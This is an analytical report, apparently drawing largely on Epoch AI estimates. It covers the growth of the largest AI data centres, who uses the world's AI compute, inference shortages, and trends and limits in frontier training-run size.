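The record for IT power has grown 2.3-fold a year, doubling every ten months. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 8 to 13 months, but the trend is based on only six records, and New Carlisle set three of them.

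Compute grows faster than power because chips improve. The two growth rates imply that compute per watt at the largest sites rises about 43% a year (3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.43). Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports a similar improvement in the energy efficiency of AI hardware, roughly 40% a year. The match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Epoch AI calculates the compute at most sites from their power and the efficiency of the chips they probably use.

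Small revisions can also change which site held a record. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed Prometheus as the leader by compute in late May, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents. On 27 November the site wasn't among Epoch AI's top five, although the fifth-largest had only 637,000. Three days later it was back, with 770,000. To see how much such errors matter, Epoch AI varied the dates and sizes at random in 1,000 simulations and refitted the compute trend each time. Most results showed compute growing between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, so the record is clearly growing fast, but the seven-month figure is approximate.

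Epoch AI expects a pause. In June it forecast that no site would have meaningfully more compute than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expected three larger ones in quick succession:

- Goodnight, a Google site, with 2.0 million H100-equivalents in October 2027
- QTS Cedar Rapids, with 3.5 million in November 2027
- Hyperion, with 3.7 million in January 2028

Colossus 2 has kept growing, which shortens the pause. Epoch AI expects the site's third building to bring it to 1.8 million in February 2027, still close to the trend. If so, the record would then barely rise for about seven months, and by October 2027 it would be roughly half the level the trend predicts. Hyperion would narrow the gap but not close it, because the trend reaches about 5 million in January 2028.

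For power, the slowdown could last longer. The three sites that Epoch AI expects to set records in 2028 would each have about half the power that the trend predicts. If the projected sites are included, growth from now on slows to 1.5 times a year, a doubling every 20 months. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence at most, because it rests on only five projected sites, whose sizes and dates are uncertain.

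Total compute could keep growing even if the record for the largest single site stood for a while, because companies are building many sites at once. A pause in that record would matter most to a developer that wanted to do a very large training run in one place, though developers may be able to spread a run across several sites.

### How long construction takes

In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the sites it tracked would take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of facility power. Some of those sites have since reached a gigawatt. Assuming typical power overheads, New Carlisle took 25 months from the first land clearing to reach that level, Stargate Abilene took 29 months and Colossus 2 took less than 16.

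The first computers start running long before a site is complete, because companies open these sites one building at a time. New Carlisle and Abilene each had computers running about 16 months after land clearing began, and Colossus 2 had them running after less than eight months. Abilene has eight buildings, each with about 103 megawatts of IT power, and the first opened more than a year before the last.

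Analysts have to infer most opening dates. Epoch AI normally assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. At Abilene, its analysts also used the number of parked cars. In March 2026 two buildings looked complete but had fewer cars outside than the two already running, which suggested that they were not yet fully in use. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) dated their opening to May.

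Forecasts of these dates have been too early. In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted when five sites would reach one gigawatt of facility power. Its later estimates of their IT power, with the usual overheads added, make it possible to check:

| Site | Forecast in November 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | Not reached by end of November |
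| Prometheus | May 2026 | Not reached by end of November |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 |

All five were late, three of them by two to four months. These forecasts were made less than a year ahead for sites already under construction, so dates in 2028 could slip by more. Epoch AI has already moved its expected completion date for Fairwater Wisconsin from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028.

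Colossus 1 is the famous exception to these build times. SpaceXAI filled a disused appliance factory with 100,000 GPUs in 122 days, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10*. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) supports this with satellite evidence, dating the start of work to 24 April 2024 and the 100,000th chip to 2 September, 131 days later. But the company didn't have to construct a building, and the chips needed only 139 megawatts of IT power, about a ninth of what Colossus 2 has now. The 122 days are a good guide to how fast a company can install chips once it has a building and electricity. At Colossus 2, SpaceXAI got electricity sooner by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi.

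### What has become of Stargate

Stargate, a $500 billion project of OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank, illustrates the distance between an announcement and a working data centre. It has seven sites in the United States. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) examined satellite images of all of them in spring 2026:

| Site | Planned facility power | Progress by spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
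| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Four of eight buildings operating |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Roof going onto the first building |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Foundations |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Steel frame and roofing of the first building |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Foundations |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Foundations |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared |

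The plans add up to more than 9 gigawatts, enough to power the equivalent of 20 million H100s. That is about as much AI compute as the world had at the end of 2025. In April 2026, 0.6 gigawatts were operating, all in Abilene.

Abilene has since doubled. In September Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings, and Epoch AI estimates that the other two were running by early November, although it has no confirmation. That would bring Stargate to about an eighth of its planned capacity. The next site is probably Shackelford County, which had no computers running in July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026). The developer planned to hand over the first building in late 2026, but the tenant must then install the computers.

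Builders are at work on nearly all of Stargate, so sceptics are wrong to call it only an announcement. Most of it is due at the end of 2028, however, and plans can change after construction begins. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, then decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over the neighbouring 900-megawatt site, so the change affected who would get the compute more than whether anyone would build it.

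In August 2026, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for a campus in Ohio with at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure, more than the seven Stargate sites together. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reports that the first 800 megawatts are due in 2028 and that construction will run through 2032. A 2028 forecast that included all 10 gigawatts would overstate the site's capacity that year by a factor of about twelve.

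### How China's sites compare

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has a large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts it at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of IT power. The 7% figure is based on the older estimate of Colossus 2's capacity, and using the newer estimate lowers it to 5.5%.

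Colossus 2 has about 18 times as much computing capacity because it has about 7.3 times as much power and gets about 2.5 times as much capacity from each megawatt.

The difference in efficiency extends beyond Horinger because other Chinese sites use similar chips. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia in chip performance and efficiency to US export controls. At another site in Inner Mongolia, run by the data-centre company VNET, Huawei chips provide about 560 H100-equivalents per megawatt, which is more than Horinger's 480 but less than half the figure for Colossus 2.

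The difference in size is a poor guide to China's total compute. Horinger isn't China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts the VNET site at 123,000 H100-equivalents, about 50% more than Horinger, and Epoch AI expects it to reach 388,000 in late 2027. ByteDance may use the site, but Epoch AI calls this speculative. China could also have a great deal of compute spread over many medium-sized sites, which a comparison of single sites would miss.

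Counting chips gives a better national picture. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies the number of chips each company makes by their performance and finds that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia. This is not a comparison of countries, since Nvidia sells worldwide and Chinese companies also use foreign chips, but it suggests that Horinger's small size reflects more than the circumstances of one site.

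Chinese companies are planning much larger sites. The AI developer DeepSeek is preparing a data centre of roughly one gigawatt at Ulanqab, near the VNET site. It could start partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028. Bloomberg reported this, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, but DeepSeek has not confirmed it. Even with a full gigawatt of IT power, the site would have only about 560,000 H100-equivalents at the VNET site's efficiency, fewer than Fairwater Atlanta has today.

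## Who uses the world's AI computing power, and for what?

Analysts have located data centres that hold roughly half of the world's AI compute, and they estimate the total by counting chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together supply the large majority of AI compute. It draws on company reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage, and most of its figures could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The figures for Nvidia are the most reliable, because the company has disclosed shipments of its main chips, and those for Amazon are the least reliable.

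### The world total

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Fewer were running, because chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if chips start running one quarter after they are sold, and about 12 million if they take two. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install chips. By late 2025 it needed only weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale well before a cloud company receives the chips, for example when it sells them to a server manufacturer.

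Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and the H100. Signs that growth has slowed further since 2024 are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between generations of chips, because Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

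The world's total AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, so companies must have sold the equivalent of about 13 million H100s that year. If they sell 2.5 times as much in 2026, the total will pass 50 million by the end of the year. Sales of Google's TPUs have recently grown faster than the trend. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Their combined computing power grew even faster, doubling to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, because the newer chips are more powerful.

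Most of this compute is in the United States and belongs to a few companies. Customs and production data in Epoch AI's *AI chips* suggest that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But they rent much of it to other companies, so ownership is a poor guide to who uses it.

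### How much the leading developers have

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the AI divisions of Google and Meta, share their parent companies' chips with other parts of the business. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each developer uses for research, training and inference combined:

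| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | OpenAI's figures for its power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips, and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips, and a guess at the division's share |
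| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Estimates of the Colossus sites |

The estimate for OpenAI is among the firmest. OpenAI disclosed that it had 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts these figures into chips by assuming that OpenAI's new capacity each year contained the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts of IT power, including its share of the server and network, so a megawatt supports about 690 of them. A GB200 chip needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s, so a megawatt supports about 1,210 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's mix averages roughly 900 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or 1.7 million in total at the end of 2025. Because the newer chips do more work per watt, OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025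 while its power only tripled.

OpenAI's cloud spending supports this estimate. It reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, enough at rental prices at the time to pay for about 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. The main uncertainty is whether OpenAI's gigawatt figure includes power for cooling. Epoch AI thinks there is a 10% chance that it does, in which case the total would fall to just over 1 million.

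The best available figure for Anthropic's computing power is 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, sent to its investors. OpenAI had reason to be biased, so Epoch AI allows for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. The figure also fits poorly with Anthropic's reported compute bill of $6.8 billion, which was only 42% of OpenAI's, while the memo implies that Anthropic had about 75% as much power. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it pays less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI pays for Nvidia's, which could explain the mismatch. As a check, Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle site alone had about 470,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Anthropic was also renting a lot of compute elsewhere, so a total above a million is plausible.

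Google DeepMind is harder to estimate, even though Google probably owns more AI compute than any other company. Google had the equivalent of about 3.4 million H100s running at the end of 2025. According to Alphabet's finance chief, about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud. But Google Cloud also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers, while the other half also serves products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

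3.4 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

DeepMind's true share of Google's compute could be anywhere between a third and two-thirds. OpenAI's apparent lead over DeepMind therefore means little.

Meta doesn't disclose how much compute it uses to run the large AI models that choose which posts and advertisements people see on Instagram and Facebook. Epoch AI estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs has about half of Meta's 1.7 million operating H100-equivalents, based partly on offhand remarks by analysts on a podcast.

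The five estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the world's operating compute if chips take three months to start running. If they take six months, the share is about half, although a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta. So the five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest probably went to smaller developers, to companies that run models anyone can download, to recommendation systems, and to models for images, video and biology. Some of it also ran the leading developers' models. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres, and counting that compute might raise OpenAI's total by as much as 25%.

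OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent developers, use a growing share of the world's AI computing power. The world total tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold and Anthropic's grew nearly sixfold from an estimated 209,000 H100-equivalents. In May 2026, outside analysts expected each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. The two companies can keep growing faster than the industry only until they use most of its chips.

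### What they spend

Spending figures are more recent than the estimates of chips, and they show Anthropic catching up:

| Period | Anthropic's compute spending | OpenAI's compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 2025 | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion |
| 2026 | $8.9 billion in the first half, nearly $10 billion in the third quarter | About $50 billion planned |

Josh You calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (November 2026) that OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. Anthropic spent only $433 million in 2023. The figure for the first half of 2026 comes from Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If Anthropic spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its total for 2026 will be about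 $29 billion, more than four times its total for 2025 but well short of OpenAI's plan.

In 2026, compute has probably outgrown spending by less than usual, because rental prices have risen.

### Experiments, final training runs and inference

For a few developers, it is possible to separate the compute they use for research and development from the compute they use to serve customers. Epoch AI has compiled figures for three of them, and its estimates for OpenAI complete the table:

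| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | About 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The figures for the two Chinese companies come from their listing documents. Anthropic's figures are rougher. The company reportedly kept 40% of its $4.5 billion revenue after the cost of serving customers, and Epoch AI treats the other 60%, or $2.7 billion, as spending on inference compute.

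The more customers a developer has, the more of its compute goes to inference. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is nearly four times its revenue for all of 2025, so inference probably takes a larger share of its compute now than it did then.

Research can grow even when its share of computing power falls. The R&D share of OpenAI's compute fell between 2024 and 2025, but half of the company's compute at the end of 2025 was about 900,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice its total a year earlier.

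Most R&D compute goes to experiments. R&D used about half of OpenAI's total compute in 2025. If final training runs took less than a quarter of its R&D compute that year, as they did in 2024, they used less than an eighth of the total.

Developers have good reasons to divide their compute this way. They usually can't tell whether a new method works until they have trained models with and without it, and they have many methods to try. A mistake in a final run can waste months of work on a large cluster, so it is worth testing each change on smaller models first. A larger model also takes more compute to run after training, so a developer that is short of chips for its customers has a strong reason to keep its models small.

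The size of a final training run is thus mostly the company's choice. If OpenAI had used all the compute it had at the end of 2025 for a single 90-day run, at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, the run would have taken about 5×10^27 FLOP, ten times as much as Grok 4. OpenAI could not have done this, because its chips were in many places and half of them were serving customers. But it could have trained a considerably larger model than Grok 4 without any new data centre, by giving up some experiments.

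For the same reason, a new data centre doesn't have to lead to a larger model. The developer may use it to run more experiments or serve more customers, or may rent it to a competitor. SpaceXAI used Colossus 1 for its own models until 2026, then agreed to lease the whole site to Anthropic. Over several years, total compute is a better guide to the size of the largest training runs, which have grown about as fast as OpenAI's total compute.

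### The shortage of inference capacity

Anthropic wanted Colossus 1 because its customers were using more AI than it could easily supply. The site had grown to about 300,000 H100-equivalents by then. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, more than twice its entire compute bill for 2025.

Rental prices also point to a shortage. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Normally it falls as better chips arrive. A one-year rental of an H100, for example, cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record capital spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand.

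The shortage lasted into the autumn, at least for Anthropic. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company bought about $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, roughly half of its compute spending. This turned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss. Long contracts are usually cheaper, so Anthropic probably bought this much at short notice because it couldn't get what it needed any other way. It has also committed $895 billion to longer-term compute.

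Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how many tokens the world's chips could produce, to find out whether the whole industry was running short of compute. It assumes that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters.

To handle a request, a model first processes the whole input at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and the chips reread the model's parameters for each token. One reading serves every request the rack is handling at that moment. But the chips must also read a separate KV cache for each conversation, a store of intermediate results that grows with the conversation.

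For a GB200 rack that serves *B* users at once, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, Epoch AI estimates the time in milliseconds as

*t* ≈ max(1.5*B*, 869 + 0.5*B*).

The first term is the time for arithmetic and the second is the time for moving data. The two can happen in parallel, so the slower one determines the total time. With few users, the rack spends most of its time reading parameters, and an extra user adds little delay. Above about 870 users, arithmetic becomes the limit, and adding users no longer increases tokens per second. Real chips are slower than the formula assumes. Epoch AI compared it with 111 test runs and found that the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed.

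After this correction, the chips could produce about 20 billion output tokens a second. That falls to 6 billion if each request has 25,000 tokens of input, and to 500 million if each has 128,000, which is typical of long agent tasks. SemiAnalysis found the same problem when it tested long agent sessions. The KV caches take up so much of the chips' fast memory that operators have to move some of the caches to slower memory or disks.

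Epoch AI's estimates of demand range from 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. Epoch assumes that every software engineer who uses AI daily uses as much of it as engineers at Apple or employees at Meta do. Token counts from Google and across the industry have grown about tenfold a year, while supply has grown about 3.4-fold a year.

These ranges are wide enough to allow opposite conclusions. With the low estimate of demand and short requests, the chips could supply a hundred times what users wanted, and at these growth rates demand would take more than four years to catch up. With the high estimate and long requests, demand was already eight times the supply. The token counts also mix cheap models with expensive ones. Rental prices and Anthropic's purchases are therefore better evidence of a shortage than the calculation, which is mainly useful for showing that capacity is likely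 to run out first for long agent tasks.

Supply for such tasks is growing faster than H100-equivalents indicate, because that measure understates how much newer chips have improved at this kind of work. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by their memory, the connections between them and their arithmetic speed. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combines the index with chip sales and finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Even the higher figure is less than half of the tenfold growth in tokens.

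If demand for computing power outgrows supply, Epoch AI expects the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Those users might not notice much loss of quality, because small models are improving quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level.

The choice of model also greatly affects how many agents the world can run. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. For comparison, the world has about 30 million software engineers.

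## How fast are training runs growing?

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so training runs can keep growing at this pace for long only if they last longer or take a growing share of the world's chips. Developers disclose little about their recent runs, and the few clues since Grok 4 suggest that growth has been slower than fivefold a year.

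### How Epoch AI measures the trend

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown fourfold to sixfold a year (90% confidence interval). It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute against release date, using models that were among the five largest by compute when they came out. The slope of the line gives the growth rate.

Few developers publish the compute used in a training run, so analysts usually have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that they prefer to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six, because this doesn't require a guess about hardware utilisation. They count only the parameters the model uses for each token. If they know only the hardware and the length of the run, they assume a utilisation of 30–50%. If they lack the data for either method, they can compare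 the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute they know.

Epoch AI labels its estimates of training compute "confident" if they should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of about 31. Its estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the run. Such errors affect the estimated growth rate less than the estimate for any single model, because training compute has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020.

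The growth rate also depends on the choice of models and years. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found that training compute for the ten largest models of any kind grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, but only about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. Growth may have been faster at first because early experiments used little of the available hardware, so developers could scale them up quickly until they needed dedicated clusters. Training compute for language models grew 9.5-fold a year from 2017, while they caught up with the largest systems in other fields. After mid-2020, it grew about fivefold a year for the largest language models.

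### What outsiders know about recent runs

Grok 4, from July 2025, is the largest run with a reasonably firm estimate, though still a rough one. Epoch AI based its estimate on xAI's disclosures about the previous model, Grok 3, and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up. It estimated that the run took 246 million H100-hours, or about 100 days on 100,000 H100s, and cost $490 million. To do the estimated 5×10^26 FLOP in that time, the chips would have had to reach 57% of their peak speed with 16-bit numbers, or 28% with 8-bit numbers. Both are just outside the usual range, so either the hours or the total FLOP is probably a little off.

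Outside observers have guessed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from 2026, took around 10^27 FLOP. The guesses are based on the hardware each company could plausibly have devoted to one run, so the actual figures may differ. For example, 200,000 H100s running for three months with 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation would do about 1.2×10^27 FLOP.

In December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate the size of the company's training runs. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many took far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that this figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A commenter there replied that "most" allows for Mythos and a few others to be larger.

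Forecasters had expected more large runs. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a slow scenario and 80 in a fast one. McCandlish's statement makes the lower end more likely, though nobody outside the companies can count these models.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company trained GPT-6 on more than 100,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, according to the Chinese gaming site 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026). At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip and 40% utilisation, a 90-day run would total 0.8×10^27 FLOP with 16-bit numbers or 1.6×10^27 with 8-bit numbers. The 90 days is a guess, so the total could easily be twice as high.

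A simple test of the trend is to start from GPT-3, which took 3×10^23 FLOP and came out in May 2020, and apply constant growth:

| Model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Prediction at 4× a year | Prediction at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2×10^25 | 1×10^25 | 3×10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 5×10^25 | 4×10^25 | 8×10^25 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5×10^26 | 4×10^26 | 11×10^26 |
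| GPT-6, by September 2026 | 8–16×10^26, if the run took 90 days | 18×10^26 | 74×10^26 |

The first two models fall between the predictions. Grok 4 is close to the fourfold line, and GPT-6 is probably on or below it. GPT-3 was unusually large for its time, which makes later growth look slower, and a developer may have done a larger run that isn't publicly known. Still, the public evidence for 2025 and 2026 fits fourfold growth better than fivefold.

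### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI has split the growth in the compute of the largest models since 2018 into three factors:

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | About 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | About 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | About 27% |

The three rates multiply to about 3.6, somewhat less than the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly over the same period, mainly because the data on chips, run length and speed cover different sets of models. Utilisation may also have improved by about 10% a year, but data on it are available for only 22 models.

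Data-centre construction allows training runs to use more chips, and better chip designs make each chip faster. Longer runs have increased training compute without either, but this source of growth will run out first.

### Why runs longer than nine months don't pay

During a training run, researchers find better methods and manufacturers release better chips. A developer who starts too early is stuck with old methods and hardware, and a competitor who starts later can finish at the same time with a better model.

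Suppose that a developer wants a model ready by a fixed date and starts the run *L* years before. The amount of computation is proportional to *L*. If methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate *r*, starting *L* years early means doing without improvements worth a factor of e^(*rL*). The value of the run is then proportional to

*L* × e^(−*rL*),

which is highest when *L* = 1/*r*. Epoch AI assumes that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year and that chips' performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year. So *r* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, and the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Given the uncertainty about both rates, Epoch AI's range is 6 to 14 months.

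Epoch AI also finds that frontier training runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, they would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer, the fivefold annual growth in training compute would slow to about 3.6-fold (5 ÷ 1.4), unless developers added chips faster.

Developers may well stop lengthening their runs sooner, because the formula's result changes little near its peak. Six-month and 12-month runs each achieve about 94% of the best possible result, while an 18-month run achieves 70%. A company that stops at six months therefore loses little and gets its chips back earlier. The limit is also less strict than the formula suggests, since developers can add new chips during a run.

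### Why a run needs a tightly connected cluster

If training runs can't get much longer, they need to use more computing power at once to keep growing, which is harder than just buying more chips. Training happens in steps. In each one, the cluster processes a batch of text, works out how to change every parameter to improve the predictions, and makes the changes. The next step starts from the changed parameters, so chips can share the work within a step but can't work on different steps at the same time.

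The run in the earlier example uses 3×10^26 FLOP to train a model with one trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens. With batches of 50 million tokens, the run has a million steps. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation does each step in about 7.5 seconds and finishes the run in 87 days.

Developers combine several ways of dividing a training step among the chips. The simplest is to split the batch. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the text, and at the end of the step all the groups average their proposed changes to the model. This average has one number per parameter, so at two bytes per number it takes up 2 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. Every group must have the average before starting the next step.

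A single copy of such a model is too large for one chip, so the developer also has to divide the model. Some chips can hold the early layers and pass their results to chips that hold the later ones. This takes little communication, but chips sit idle at the start and end of each batch, waiting for work. Developers can also split the arithmetic inside each layer. The chips then have to combine their results several times per layer, or hundreds of times in each pass through the model, so engineers keep them in the same rack, where connections are fastest.

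Batch size limits the number of useful chips. In the example, each of the 100,000 chips handles 500 tokens per step on average. With a million chips, each would handle only 50. The arithmetic would take 0.75 seconds instead of 7.5, but the chips would spend a larger share of their time waiting, because the groups would still have to exchange the same changes and the data would still have to pass through all the layers in order.

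A larger batch would keep the chips busy, but it speeds up training only up to a point. Each step averages the proposed changes to the model over the batch, and averaging over more text makes them more accurate. Once they are accurate enough, doubling the batch no longer halves the number of steps, and the extra computation is mostly wasted. Larger clusters also fail more often, and one broken or slow chip can hold up all the others. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood reports that Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, named fault tolerance as a requirement for the next tenfold increase after GPT-4.5.

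### Training across several sites

A developer without a large enough site can connect several. The practical way is to keep whole copies of the model at each site and split only the batch between them. In the example, two sites would each have to send the other 2 terabytes per step. Doing this while the chips are calculating would require a link that carries about 2 terabits per second in each direction, which is possible over dedicated optical fibre.

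Distance adds little delay in this arrangement, because a signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre and a step takes 7.5 seconds. But if the sites split the arithmetic inside each layer, they would have to wait for hundreds of these trips every time data passed through the model. With 400 trips, that would add 2 seconds per pass, and one step can involve many passes.

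Developers can reduce the traffic between sites further by letting each site train alone for many steps before the sites average their parameters. The sites' copies of the model diverge in the meantime, which can make the final model worse. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites because much of the work is running the model on tasks. Distant sites can do that on their own, send back the model's attempts and collect updated parameters from time to time.

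OpenAI has already trained one model, GPT-4.5, on more than one cluster. Tootoonchian said that the compute for it "was not available as part of one cluster", so the company had to change how its software managed the run. His statement doesn't specify how far apart the clusters were, and they could have been in neighbouring buildings. But OpenAI chose the extra engineering over a smaller run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes multi-cluster training as less efficient, so a single large site still has an advantage.

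### What the largest site could train

Colossus 2, the largest known site, has the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s. If its owner used all of them for one run of 90 days, at 40% utilisation and with 16-bit numbers, the total would be

1.5 million × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8×10^6 s ≈ 5×10^27 FLOP.

That is about nine times as much as Grok 4 used, and roughly what the largest run would use in December 2026 if growth from Grok 4 were fivefold a year. So one site already has enough chips to keep the largest run on that trend.

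Companies rarely use a whole site this way, because the chips have other uses. The run would take 3.2 billion H100-hours, worth $6.5 billion at the price of about $2 an hour that Epoch AI used for Grok 4, and the company would be risking all of it on one model. Sites also open one building at a time, and the first buildings are usually serving customers or running experiments before the last one is ready.

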